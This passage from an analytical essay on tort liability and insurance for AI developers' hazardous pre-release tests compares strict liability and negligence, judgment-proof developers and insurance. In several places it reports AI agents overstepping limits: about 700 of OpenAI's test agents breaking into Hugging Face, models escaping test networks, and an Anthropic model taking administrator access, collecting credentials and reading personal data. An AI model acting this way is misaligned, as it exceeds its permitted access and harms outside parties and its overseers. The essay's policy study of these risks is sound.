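| (f) Danger outweighs value | Disputed | Probably not | Probably not | Disputed |

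In case A, the printing company with the wrecked presses has a reasonable argument on most of the factors, and its loss is physical. Place is an odd factor to apply to software, but it makes some sense if an internet-connected computer is treated like a crowded neighborhood and an isolated network like a desert.

The value factor could still defeat the claim, because developers use these tests to find out what their models can do. *Just Strict Liability*, a law review article, warns about this sort of reasoning because judges who treat strict liability as a policy tool can in effect subsidize the activities they like by classifying them as ordinarily dangerous. The printer would do better in a state that follows the *Restatement (Third)*, where judges don't weigh value separately, but it would still have to win the argument about reasonable care.

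Under the *Restatement (Third)*, strict liability also doesn't protect people who come into contact with an abnormally dangerous activity to get some benefit from it, and the partner in B and the user in C both chose to use the system for their own purposes. A neighbor whose house burns down because of someone else's beta agent doesn't have this problem, but would still have to show that household agents are abnormally dangerous, and would probably fail. Product liability is a much better fit for the neighbor's claim.

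In case D, the policy argument favors strict liability, but the case law does not. After publishing the weights, the developer can't prevent misuse by being careful, so its choice was whether to publish at all. Posner thought strict liability could improve this kind of decision. But a court would probably treat the developer as a seller, blame the criminal for the attack, and leave the hospital to sue for negligence.

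## Would strict liability lead developers to run the right number of risky tests?

In a simple economic model, strict liability leads developers to run the right number of risky tests if they pay for all the harm and outsiders can do little to protect themselves. But the model also assumes that only the developer benefits from a test. If the public benefits a lot too, strict liability leads to too few tests, and a negligence rule, which tends to lead to too many, can come closer to the right number.

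### Care and activity

Economists who study accidents distinguish between the care level, which is how many precautions someone takes each time they do something risky, and the activity level, which is how often they do it. Drivers choose how fast to go and how many trips to make. A developer likewise chooses how well to contain a hacking test and how many to run.

The standard analysis is Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). It calls the activity level y, but a later survey, Shavell's *Liability for Accidents* (2005), has a neater version that calls it z. Applied to testing, the symbols mean:

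- x is what the developer spends on care for each test.
- p(x) is the probability that a test causes an accident, which falls as x rises.
- h is the harm an accident does to outsiders.
- z is the number of tests.
- b(z) is the total value of the tests to the developer. Each extra test adds less than the one before.

Each test costs society x + p(x)h, the care plus the expected harm. The best outcome for everyone together is the one that maximizes

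b(z) − z(x + p(x)h).

The best care level, x*, minimizes x + p(x)h, the cost of care plus the expected harm from each test. The best number of tests, z*, is the number at which the value of one more test has fallen to x* + p(x*)h.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for both the care and the harm, so its profit equals the expression above. It therefore chooses x* and z* out of self-interest.

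Now suppose the rule is negligence, and courts require exactly x* and never make mistakes. The developer spends x*. Spending more would be a waste, and spending less would make it liable for the harm, which would cost it more than x* overall. So negligence gets care right. But a developer that has spent x* pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, and its profit is

b(z) − zx*.

A developer liable only for negligence keeps adding tests until the benefit of one more equals x*, the cost of taking reasonable care in that test. It runs too many because it ignores p(x*)h, the expected harm that remains despite that care. The excess matters more when the remaining harm is large. Shavell (2018), in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, therefore thinks the law is right to ask whether an activity stays dangerous even with reasonable care.

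Real courts also see only some of the care that people take. Shavell gives the example of a construction firm that keeps an old crane because it knows an accident victim would struggle to prove that the firm needed a new one. At an AI company, it might be similarly hard to prove how closely the night staff read the alerts. Under strict liability, the court doesn't need to know how much care the company took, because it only has to establish the harm and who caused it.

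### Four tests

Suppose a developer is considering four hazardous tests of an unreleased model. Each needs $1 million of containment and would still cause $4 million in expected harm to outsiders, for instance through a 4% chance of $100 million in damage. Each successive test is worth less to the developer because it partly repeats what earlier tests found.

| Test | Value to the developer | Cost of care | Expected harm to outsiders | Net gain to everyone |
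|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 2 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1 | 4 | −1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 4 | −3 |

Running two tests is best, for a total gain of $7 million. Under negligence, a careful developer pays only $1 million per test. All four tests are worth more than that to the developer, so it runs them all and makes $19 million. Outsiders expect to lose $16 million, which reduces the total gain to $3 million. Under strict liability, each test costs the developer $5 million, so it stops after two.

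Courts could reduce the number of tests under negligence by demanding more care than x*. Suppose spending another $1.5 million per test on containment would cut the expected harm by $1 million. The Hand formula doesn't require this precaution, because it costs more than it saves. If courts required it anyway, the fourth test would no longer be worth running for the developer, and the total gain would rise from $3 million to $4.5 million. Shavell shows that the best legal standard under negligence is generally higher than x* for this reason. The fix is awkward, though, because a court would have to call a developer careless for omitting a precaution that wasn't worth its cost.

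Strict liability leads the developer to run the right number of tests only if it expects to pay the full $4 million per test. If half the victims never learned whose model had harmed them, the developer would expect to pay $2 million per test and would run the third test too. The same thing would happen if the law didn't count part of the harm, such as copied data or wasted working time, or if the developer couldn't afford the damages.

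The developer also has to know the risk. If it thinks the chance of an accident is 1% when it is really 4%, it expects to pay only $1 million per test and again runs at least three. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) argues that liability works even when people disagree about how dangerous AI is, because nobody has to settle the question in advance. Legislators and judges don't have to settle it, but the developer still acts on its own estimate, and if that estimate is too low, it will run too many tests until accidents lead it to raise the estimate.

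The result in the example doesn't depend on how many other companies run similar tests. Shavell therefore objects to the American requirement that an activity be uncommon before strict liability applies, and found no other country that has it. If hacking tests became common, the requirement would remove strict liability when there were the most tests to discourage. Posner and others have defended the requirement by arguing that common activities are usually valuable, so people would continue them under any liability rule. Shavell replies that an activity can be very valuable overall even if some instances of it are not worth doing. In the example, the four tests are worth $23 million in total to the developer, but it would still skip two of them under strict liability.

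### When victims can protect themselves

So far we have assumed that only the developer could affect the risk, but the printing company in case A could also reduce it by installing security updates, keeping backups or taking its presses off the internet.

Strict liability usually comes with a defense of contributory or comparative negligence, under which careless victims lose some or all of their compensation. This gives the printer a reason to take the precautions that courts can check, but no financial reason to connect fewer machines to the internet, because the developer will pay if something goes wrong. Under negligence, the printer bears its own losses whenever the developer was careful, so it has a reason to take precautions and to limit how many machines it connects.

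Shavell proves that no liability rule based on the two sides' care and the victim's losses can lead both sides to choose the right levels of care and activity. The developer runs the right number of tests only if it bears the whole loss, and the printer connects the right number of machines only if it does too. They can't both bear the whole loss when one pays damages to the other, though Shavell points out that they could in theory if the developer paid the damages to the government and the victim got nothing. The choice of rule therefore depends on whose activity it is more important to limit.

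Shavell thinks the injurer's behavior is usually more important to control than the victim's. Injurers tend to have more ways of reducing the risk, and people who might be killed have a good reason to be careful whatever the law says. He calls these views "empirical intuitions" and admits that the point about victims doesn't hold if only property is at risk. This weakens his argument here, because the known victims of AI tests have lost data, security and working time.

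Still, strict liability probably wouldn't make the printer careless. Criminals attack the same computers and hardly ever pay compensation, so the printer needs good security anyway. It also can't do less business with a developer it has never dealt with.

Partners in a limited preview and users of a public beta, by contrast, decide how long to run the system and what to connect it to. Shavell makes a similar point about power mowers. If the manufacturer pays for every accident, careful owners have no financial reason to mow less often. Negligence works well for such products if customers understand the risk, since they treat their own expected losses as part of the price. Beta users probably don't understand the risk, and if so, neither rule leads people both to buy and to use the product the right amount. The economic case for strict liability is therefore weaker in cases B and C than in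 case A.

### Can a court call the test itself careless?

Under the model's assumptions, a court deciding a negligence claim never considers whether the developer should have run the test. This is consistent with Weil's expectation that courts will take a narrow view of carelessness.

*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks* makes the related criticism that a negligence rule does too little to discourage riskier ways of doing the same thing. For example, a developer might run a test on its most capable model when testing a weaker one would have answered the question.

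Ramakrishnan disagrees with Weil. He accepts that few judges would let a jury blame a truck driver for taking a longer, prettier route to the grocery store, even though it puts more pedestrians at risk. But he thinks this is because society tolerates that sort of driving, and he sees no similar tolerance for releasing an AI system that might do serious harm. He also argues that the distinction between care and activity is flexible, because the same decision could count as too much AI development or as too little care in developing AI. For example, if OpenAI had paused its hacking tests in July 2026, the pause would have been both a precaution and a reduction in testing.

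He cites *Lance v. Wyeth*, which held that selling a drug at all can be negligent, and *Bolton v. Stone* (1951), an English case about a woman hit by a ball outside a cricket ground. Lord Reid said that if people couldn't play cricket on a ground without creating a substantial risk, "it should not be played there at all".

These cases show that a court can call a whole activity careless. But the cricket club won, because players had hit the ball out of the ground only a handful of times in about thirty years. The cases are also about whether to do something at all, while the economic argument is mostly about how much of it to do. The four tests in the example bring a combined gain of $3 million, so a court that judged the program as a whole would approve of it. To reach the right answer, the court would have to look at the third and fourth tests separately and weigh what the developer hoped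 to learn from each against its risk.

Courts might sometimes be able to judge whether a developer should have run a test at all. According to Shavell, they leave the activity level out of negligence because they don't have the information to judge it. Nobody can say how many miles a particular person ought to drive. He expected courts to consider the activity level where the right level was easy to see. A major hacking test may well have a written plan and a manager who approved it, which makes it easier to judge than a car trip. If a model had already broken out of five test networks, a jury could reasonably ask what the developer expected to learn from a sixth. Judging thousands of small automated runs would be much harder. Negligence can therefore cover the decision to run a test, as Ramakrishnan says, but probably only in clear cases, so Weil's argument is still mostly convincing.

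### When the public benefits too

A hazardous test can help people other than the developer. It might reveal a flaw in widely used software, show governments what the next generation of models will be able to do, or prevent accidents after release. Suppose each of the four tests brings the public $3 million of such benefits.

The net gains from the four tests are now $8 million, $5 million, $2 million and zero, so running three tests is as good as running four. Strict liability still leads to two tests, because the developer pays for the harm and receives none of the public benefit. Negligence still leads to four. The next table shows how the comparison changes with the size of the public benefit, in millions of dollars.

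| Public benefit per test | Best possible total gain | Total gain under strict liability (two tests) | Total gain under negligence (four tests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| 1 | 9 | 9 | 7 |
| 2 | 12 | 11 | 11 |
| 3 | 15 | 13 | 15 |

The ideal charge for each test is the expected harm minus the public benefit. If a test has an expected harm of $4 million and a public benefit of $3 million, the ideal charge is $1 million. The developer pays $4 million under strict liability and nothing under negligence, so negligence is closer to the ideal. The two rules would be equally far from it if the public benefit were $2 million, half the expected harm. Nobody has measured the expected harm or the public benefit of real tests.

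Shavell illustrates this problem with a blasting firm. Each job does $5,000 of harm and brings other people $1,000 of benefits, so the firm's price should rise by $4,000. Strict liability raises it by $5,000, and negligence doesn't raise it at all. He proposes combining strict liability with a $1,000 subsidy. In the AI example, a subsidy of $3 million per test would lead the developer to run the third test and leave it indifferent about the fourth.

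Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, takes the same view and suggests grants, tax credits and prizes for AI development that benefits the public. He points out that Congress has already allocated billions of dollars to such subsidies. He considers exempting developers from liability a badly targeted subsidy, which would make sense only if liability prevented more public benefit than harm and the government had no more precise way to reward the benefits.

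Ramakrishnan treats public benefits as a central reason to prefer negligence. He draws on the law professor Keith Hylton's argument that the choice between strict liability and negligence should depend on an activity's benefits to others as well as its risks. He doubts that a government could work out the right subsidy even for driving, and general-purpose models have far more uses than cars.

Ramakrishnan also points out that a general subsidy for AI development wouldn't change particular decisions. In the example, a developer given an unconditional grant of $12 million would still run only two tests. The grant would have to be conditional on running the third. He thinks legislatures are unlikely to create such a precise subsidy, and that until they do, courts have good reason not to impose strict liability on activities that benefit the public.

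Most of his examples, though, involve released models, such as one that answers questions about safe doses of a common medicine. If the developer is strictly liable whenever someone uses an answer to harm themselves, it will probably make the model refuse too often, and no government could subsidize each useful reply. Major hazardous tests are much easier to count, and a government body could commission them directly.

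If developers were paid per test, they could split one test into ten. Paying for published findings would be better, since the public learns nothing from results that stay inside the company. As things stand, Ramakrishnan's objection is a good reason for a judge to hesitate to adopt strict liability, but it is weaker against legislation, which could create the liability and the subsidy together.

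Developers could also receive some of the public benefit without a subsidy. A test that reveals a dangerous flaw prevents accidents after release, which saves money for a developer that would have had to pay for them. Suppose the whole $3 million comes from preventing such accidents. If strict liability applied both before and after release, the developer would save the $3 million itself and run the third test. If strict liability applied only before release and negligence applied afterward, the developer would pay for all the harm its tests caused but save much less from the harm they prevented, because a careful developer isn't liable under negligence for accidents that happen despite its care.

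A test is risky for outsiders, but it is also a precaution for the people who will later use the model. This is an argument against a stricter rule for the pre-release stage alone. Such a rule might also lead developers to skip previews. Strict liability after release wouldn't solve the whole problem, however, because it wouldn't reward a developer for discoveries that make other companies' models safer, or for preventing harm that the law doesn't compensate.

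### What is the activity level of an AI model?

For a driver, the activity level is roughly the number of miles. For a model there are several candidates, and they suit different cases.

| Measure | Where it fits best | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | Harm during training; theft of a model's weights | One run can produce a model that goes through thousands of tests |
| Test runs | Case A, an internal test that harms an outsider | One test can involve thousands of agents |
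| Hours of autonomous work | Internal use for work | An hour with internet access is riskier than an hour without it |
| Number of preview or beta users | Cases B and C | A few users may create most of the risk |

OpenAI's July 2026 hacking test could count as one test or as tens of thousands, one for each agent the company launched. A government that wanted to tax or subsidize testing would have to decide which to count. Strict liability avoids this problem because the developer pays when there is an accident, and can decide for itself whether to run fewer tests, use fewer agents or give them less time.

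In the simple model, doubling the activity doubles the expected harm. Shavell says his results don't depend on this assumption, but it describes AI agents poorly. About 700 of OpenAI's agents cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face, so twice as many agents might be more than twice as dangerous. A test can also make later tests safer if staff fix the weaknesses it reveals. A strictly liable developer has reason to consider both effects when deciding how large a test to run.

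Shavell notes that negligence also fails to control other decisions that courts leave out of the standard of care, such as a firm's research into safety technology. If courts only check whether an AI developer used the best containment methods available, the developer has little reason under negligence to invent better ones. Weil considers the stronger incentive for safety research a major advantage of strict liability, because nobody yet knows how to make highly capable AI systems reliably safe.

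### Do firms cut back when liability rises?

There is little direct evidence that any of this happens in practice. Shavell predicts how people would respond to strict liability for driving, hunting and rail freight, but does not measure their responses. He suggests, for example, that delivery companies would combine more loads to drive fewer miles.

Ramakrishnan offers one real-world example, vaccines. He thinks it likely that liability, including strict product liability, drove some vaccines off the market or reduced their production. He cites the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom, who found that after Congress shielded manufacturers, research flourished, companies won approval for several new vaccines, and prices partly stabilized. This suggests that firms respond to liability, and that the response can be harmful when a product benefits many people besides the buyer. But the vaccine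 makers faced several kinds of claim, so their experience doesn't isolate the effect of strict liability. They were also selling a finished product, not deciding how many experiments to run.

AI has no comparable record of how paying damages affects testing, because no developer is known to have paid an outsider for an accident in an internal test. The effect could be small. In the example, strict liability stops two tests because they are worth only $4 million and $2 million to the developer. If each test helped the developer release a major model a few weeks before its competitors, it could be worth hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer would then run all four tests under either rule, and the main difference would be whether it or the outsiders paid for the damage.

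## Can developers pay for large losses, and will insurers cover them?

The largest developers could probably pay for any publicly known test accident so far, but a trillion-dollar disaster would bankrupt almost any of them, and insurers couldn't cover it either. A company that can't pay the full damages, known as "judgment-proof", has too little reason to be careful because it can't lose more than it owns.

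### A $200 billion disaster and a $5 billion company

Ramakrishnan argues that in this situation strict liability often gives companies worse incentives than negligence does. In one of his examples, a developer with $5 billion in assets could cause a disaster that does $200 billion in damage. The risk of disaster is 2% if the developer does nothing, 1% with a basic safety regime, 0.5% with an advanced one, and 0.1% with a comprehensive one.

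The table shows costs in millions of dollars. Under strict liability, the firm's expected payment is the chance of disaster times $5 billion, the most it can pay.

| Safety regime | Cost of the regime | Chance of disaster | Expected harm | Firm's expected payment | Firm's total cost | Total cost to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | 4,000 | 100 | 100 | 4,000 |
| Basic | 10 | 1% | 2,000 | 50 | 60 | 2,010 |
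| Advanced | 50 | 0.5% | 1,000 | 25 | 75 | 1,050 |
| Comprehensive | 200 | 0.1% | 200 | 5 | 205 | 400 |

The comprehensive regime is best for society as a whole, but under strict liability the firm chooses the basic one. Moving from the basic to the comprehensive regime would prevent $1.8 billion in expected harm but save the firm only $45 million.

Now suppose the rule is negligence and courts require the advanced regime. If the firm adopts it, it spends $50 million and owes nothing after a disaster. Its best alternative, the basic regime, would cost $60 million, so it complies. Negligence halves the risk compared with strict liability, as Ramakrishnan says it should.

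But the Hand formula would require the comprehensive regime, which costs $150 million more than the advanced one and prevents another $800 million of expected harm. If courts required it, the firm would need to spend $200 million to avoid liability. It would do better to ignore the standard, adopt the basic regime and risk bankruptcy, at an expected cost of $60 million. The two rules then produce the same result.

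Ramakrishnan says negligence gives the firm a significant incentive to adopt both of the better regimes, depending on how closely the verdict would follow the reduction in risk. His figures support this only for the advanced regime. Even under a stricter official standard, the firm would choose that regime if it expected a jury to excuse it more than 60% of the time for adopting it and never for doing less. The comprehensive regime costs $200 million, and no verdict could make it worthwhile for a firm that can otherwise limit its costs to $60 million.

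The comparison changes if the firm is richer. It would choose the comprehensive regime once its assets passed $37.5 billion under strict liability, or $30 billion under negligence with that regime as the standard. Negligence therefore has a small advantage if courts set the standard correctly. If they set it too low, at the advanced regime, a rich firm would adopt only that regime under negligence but the comprehensive one under strict liability.

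A better example from Ramakrishnan is a developer with assets of less than $1 trillion that can release a model in one of two ways. One carries a 1% risk of a $1 trillion disaster, and the other is more profitable but carries a 1% risk of a $5 trillion disaster. Under strict liability, the developer chooses the more profitable release, because either disaster would bankrupt it. Under negligence, a jury might find the developer not liable if it had chosen the less dangerous release.

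He adds that under negligence, a company's lawyers can tell its managers that following best practice offers some protection from ruin. He thinks they can't make that argument under strict liability. That goes too far, because a precaution that makes the disaster less likely also makes ruin less likely, though in the table that reduction isn't worth very much.

### Which developers could pay?

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, asked which AI companies could survive a sudden $20 billion liability. He considers that about the most that commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon clearly could survive such a loss, but smaller developers such as Mistral and Cohere probably couldn't. OpenAI and Anthropic might have had to raise the money from investors, who could have decided to leave instead.

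Anthropic's finances have changed a great deal since then. Its revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026 (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*), and it holds $112.4 billion in cash (Blake 2026, *Anthropic IPO S-1 Shows $80.7B Loss on $16.3B Revenue*). Under strict liability, a firm with that much to lose would choose the comprehensive regime in Ramakrishnan's example.

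But not all of a developer's cash would be available to victims. Anthropic has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to cloud computing and equipment leases, and some of those contracts require minimum payments regardless of demand (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*). Missing some payments could also trigger defaults on other contracts. If the company went bankrupt after a disaster, victims would have to share what was left with its suppliers and lenders, and any lender with collateral would be paid first.

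A large developer can pay for the printing company's presses in case A, or even the $50 million of damage in the earlier example, so the judgment-proof problem is no reason to reject strict liability for ordinary test accidents.

Even a $50 million liability could bankrupt a small developer, a university that publishes a model's weights, or a nonprofit evaluator. A rich company might also deliberately shield its assets from liability by running its riskiest tests through a subsidiary with few assets, because American courts usually don't make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts.

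### Punitive damages for near misses

In Noema, Weil imagines an AI system that kills a million people. The compensation would bankrupt the system's developer and use up any plausible insurance policy, so the developer would have no financial reason to care whether the disaster could be even worse. Making several companies share the liability wouldn't solve this, since by Weil's estimate it would raise the largest payable sum by less than a factor of ten.

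*Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* proposes a different solution. When a smaller accident results from the same danger that could cause a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the compensation. The developer would in effect pay for the possible catastrophe in installments, before it happened.

In Ramakrishnan's example, the firm can't pay $195 billion of the $200 billion. Suppose there are 50 near misses for every disaster. The court would then charge the firm $195 billion divided by 50, or $3.9 billion, for each near miss. If each safety regime reduced near misses and disasters by the same proportion, the firm would face the full expected cost of its choices and adopt the comprehensive regime.

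If there were only ten near misses for every disaster, the punitive damages would be $19.5 billion, nearly four times what the firm owns, so it could not pay those in full either. Weil accepts that his proposal works badly if developers expect few warnings before a catastrophe.

Existing law is another obstacle. US courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so a careful developer would not owe them even under strict liability. Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. He thinks courts have the power to drop the conduct requirement and to count harm that never happened, but that legislation is more likely to make these changes. The US Supreme Court might also strike down such large awards, since it said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards far above nine times the compensation would satisfy the Constitution. If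 a near miss did $10 million of damage, punitive damages of $3.9 billion would be 390 times the compensation.

Someone would also have to estimate the risk of the catastrophe. Weil calls this a "formidable epistemic challenge" in a commentary for the Institute for Law & AI, and has asked technical researchers to work on it. After the July 2026 break-in, for example, one expert might say that agents able to enter Hugging Face's systems had a 1-in-1,000 chance of shutting down a hospital network, and another 1 in a million. Punitive damages based on those estimates would differ by a factor of a thousand.

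A developer might also prevent the near misses without preventing the catastrophe. For example, it could train a model to stop committing small, noticeable break-ins while doing little about its ability or willingness to commit a serious one. To address this, Weil would award punitive damages only to the extent that the cheapest way of preventing the small accident would also reduce the large risk. This condition is sensible, but it requires the court to make another estimate.

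### Why unreleased models are hard to insure

If a developer can't pay for a disaster, an insurer might. An insurer needs to know how often losses happen and what they cost, and it needs many independent losses. It also wants a limit on the worst loss and a way to check that its customers are being careful.

A model that nobody has used yet has no loss record, and the previous model's record may be a poor guide to its losses. *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) compares AI with cybersecurity, where insurers also lacked loss data. Most companies didn't have to report attacks, so they didn't disclose them. Early cyber policies mainly covered breaches of personal data, because state laws required companies to report those. Even after insurers had built up their own records, ransomware claims jumped unexpectedly in 2019 and 2020, and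 insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums.

AI tests are at least as secretive, so an insurer can't calculate the rate of accidents any better than a court can.

Losses from unreleased models are also highly correlated. A car insurer has millions of customers, and one driver's crash hardly affects the chance of another's. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and each can run thousands of copies of one model, all with the same faults, as OpenAI did in July. Victims may also share weaknesses, so a model that finds a flaw in a popular operating system can break into many companies at once. Schwarcz and Wolff say that insurers facing similar risks in cybersecurity have been cautious about how much cover they sell and have kept deductibles high.

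The size of the worst loss is unknown because one purpose of testing is to find out what a model can do. An insurer can limit its exposure by capping the policy, but losses above the cap remain uninsured. Trout's $20 billion ceiling is a tenth of the damage in Ramakrishnan's example. US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion in spare capital, and they need it for hurricanes, fires and all the other losses they insure.

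Schwarcz and Wolff explain that cyber insurers found it difficult to check their customers' precautions. Insurers send long questionnaires, which often miss the technical details that determine whether a safeguard works. Because insurers can't measure a customer's risk well, they mostly set premiums by its revenue or industry. A company that improves its security may therefore pay the same premium as before. There is also little agreement on which AI safeguards work best.

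This last problem is less serious for tests than for released models. Nobody knows how to check reliably whether a model will behave well with millions of users, but an engineer can check whether a test network is connected to the internet, whether monitoring covers the test, and whether somebody answers the alerts at night. An insurer would need access to the developer's systems and staff, perhaps like the access METR's team is getting at Anthropic, and the developer would have to tell the insurer whenever the tests changed.

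### What insurance policies cover now

Most US businesses have general liability insurance, which pays when somebody sues them for injury or property damage. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the data company Verisk, writes standard wording that many insurers use. Since January 2026, ISO has offered insurers an optional exclusion for generative AI, as Jones Day's *AEye on Coverage Maximizing Insurance for AI Risks Amid Emerging Exclusions* (2026) explains.

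The exclusion's definition of generative AI covers any system that is trained on data and has the "ability to create content or responses", including computer code, according to Independent Agent's *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*. Almost every frontier model fits this definition. The definition doesn't distinguish between finished and experimental models, so a developer can't avoid the exclusion by calling its model a beta or a research prototype.

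The broadest version excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury (such as defamation) arising from generative AI. If a developer's policy contained it, the insurer wouldn't pay for the printing company's presses. The developer would still be liable and would have to pay with its own money. The printing company might recover from its own property or cyber insurer, which could then sue the developer to get the money back.

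Insurers have increasingly asked state regulators for permission to use ISO's three AI exclusions, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026). Smart Insurance AI's blog post *What Major Insurers Won't Cover When AI Goes Wrong in Your Business* (2026) lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Great American and W. R. Berkley as companies that have filed to exclude or limit AI liabilities. A blog is weak evidence for this list, and a filing doesn't show how many customers have the exclusion in their policies. But the Australian site Insurance News reports that, according to the broker Gallagher, exclusions have started to appear in general liability policies.

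This had begun before the July break-in. In September, *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026) reported that most insurers' policies still didn't mention AI and that the market had no clear standard. That omission can help the developer, because courts tend to interpret ambiguous policies in the customer's favor.

Other types of policy might cover some losses. According to the law firm Fenwick, cyber policies could cover data breaches involving AI, and technology errors-and-omissions policies could cover liability for faulty software. But errors-and-omissions insurance is mainly for companies whose products or services fail their customers. That suits case B, where a partner loses a database during a limited preview. In case A, an insurer might refuse the printer's claim because the printer was never a customer.

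According to Trout, insurance brokers generally expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen by late 2025. But he considers it almost certain that these policies exclude warlike acts, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. If an escaped model shut down a power grid, the developer might have no cover.

Some insurers sell policies specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has covered the performance of AI systems since 2018, and the start-up Armilla launched a policy through Lloyd's of London in 2025. Armilla's policy pays when an AI tool performs worse than it did when the insurer first assessed it. This is useful to a business with a customer-service chatbot but much less useful for an unreleased model, because nobody has yet established how the model normally performs. Such a policy also may not pay if a model breaks into another company's systems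 during a hacking test, because the model may be performing very well when it does so.

### How developers insure themselves

In October 2026, Anthropic told investors in the filing for its planned stock market listing that its current insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI incidents, as Zeballos-Roig (2026) reported in *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*. It added that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, might lack the money or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

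Companies list almost every imaginable risk in IPO filings, partly to protect themselves against shareholder lawsuits. But Anthropic has already had one large loss that its insurance didn't fully cover, the $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books, according to Sellers (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Sellers also reported that Anthropic has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover another party's losses without limit. Anthropic admits that it isn't clear whether the liability limits in its contracts will hold up when AI agents cause the harm, according to Franzen (2026) in *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT*.

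Anthropic also told investors about accidents in its own testing. Mills reports that in one case a model found a password, used it to gain administrator access, collected more credentials, changed system settings and read someone's personal information. An insurer would ask about this incident before covering further tests.

The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of the newspaper's sources said the true figure was much lower. Even $300 million would cover only 0.15% of the damage in Ramakrishnan's example.

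Developers can also insure themselves through a captive, an insurance company that they own. Naik (2026) reports in *AI Data Centers Are on Track to Fuel 'Explosive' Growth* that captives are growing quickly in the AI industry, but this growth is in coverage for physical risks to data centers. A captive can set money aside for victims, but it doesn't bring in an outside insurer who can refuse to cover a dangerous test.

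### What compulsory insurance would change

Weil wants legislators to require liability insurance for training and deploying advanced AI, with more cover for models with more dangerous abilities. The amount would depend on the abilities the developer expected the model to have before training, and on test results before deployment. A developer that couldn't persuade an insurer to sell it an affordable policy couldn't go ahead. He thinks insurers would be more cautious than developers whose managers underestimate the risk.

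Legislators would have to decide where hazardous tests fit into this plan. A developer needs to test a model to find out how much insurance to carry, but in case A the test itself causes the harm. An insurer could cover a program of tests under agreed conditions, such as a separate network and continuous monitoring, and require the developer to seek its approval again before changing those conditions.

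Ramakrishnan's example shows how insurance might change a developer's choice. Suppose the developer is strictly liable and has to buy $20 billion of cover in addition to its own $5 billion, and the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay. The premium would be $200 million with the basic regime, $100 million with the advanced one and $20 million with the comprehensive one. The developer's total cost, including the regime and its own expected loss, would be $260 million, $175 million and $225 million. It would now choose the advanced regime instead of the basic one, halving the risk. It still wouldn't choose the comprehensive one, because most of the $200 billion loss would remain uninsured.

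This works only if the insurer can tell the regimes apart. If it charged every developer the same premium, the firm would go back to the basic regime. The policy would then provide $20 billion for victims without making a disaster less likely.

Insurance could make smaller accidents more likely. If insurance fully covers a $50 million break-in and the premium doesn't depend on precautions, the developer has less financial reason to prevent the break-in than it would without insurance. Economists call this moral hazard. Insurers limit it with deductibles, inspections and the threat of cancelling the policy.

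### Would insurers make tests safer?

Supporters of compulsory insurance think insurers would act a little like regulators. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance rewards companies for measuring their risks accurately and learning which safety measures work. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* gives an example from cybersecurity. Insurers in the 2010s were nervous about risks they couldn't assess, and multi-factor authentication, which requires more than a password to log in, became standard.

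Schwarcz and Wolff draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same industry. Insurers asked for multi-factor authentication, encryption and firewalls, but often had no good evidence about which measures worked best. Their own claims records were incomplete, in part because the lawyers they supplied to oversee investigations didn't always want such details in writing, where an opponent in court might find them. Insurers also kept their checks light for fear of losing customers to competitors. Schwarcz and Wolff expect AI insurers to help developers use lawyers and symbolic safeguards to limit their liability, without making AI much safer.

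These accounts are compatible. Insurers can help spread precautions that people already understand, as multi-factor authentication shows, but they are much worse at discovering new ones. Many of the important precautions for hacking tests are familiar, such as isolating the network, keeping real passwords out of it, recording what the agents do, and stopping when an alert sounds. An insurer that required these in June 2026 might well have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, but it could have helped much less with training a model that doesn't try to escape.

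Competition between insurers could reduce even these requirements to a checklist. Trout therefore wants a narrow mandate with high limits, covering only catastrophic risks and a few major developers. He would ban pure captives and encourage a single specialized insurer, ideally a mutual, which its customers would own. With only one insurer, a developer couldn't shop around for an easier inspection. Trout thinks a broader mandate with low limits and few restrictions would have a worse effect, because customers and ordinary liability already give companies more reason to prevent small losses than catastrophic ones.

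He also doesn't expect an insurance mandate to do much about the largest companies' inability to pay damages that exceed their assets, because those assets are already so much larger than any policy. For these companies, a mandate would mainly help by counteracting other pressures, such as the race for market share and founders' overconfidence.

*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) also favors a mutual, which would enforce standards, have members review one another's incidents, and pool safety research. Members would have a reason to be strict, because they would pay for one another's accidents. But as competitors, they would be reluctant to show one another unreleased models, and they might all prefer lenient rules. Trout and Dattani also have an interest in the subject, because Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which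 Dattani co-founded. The company didn't fund Trout's paper.

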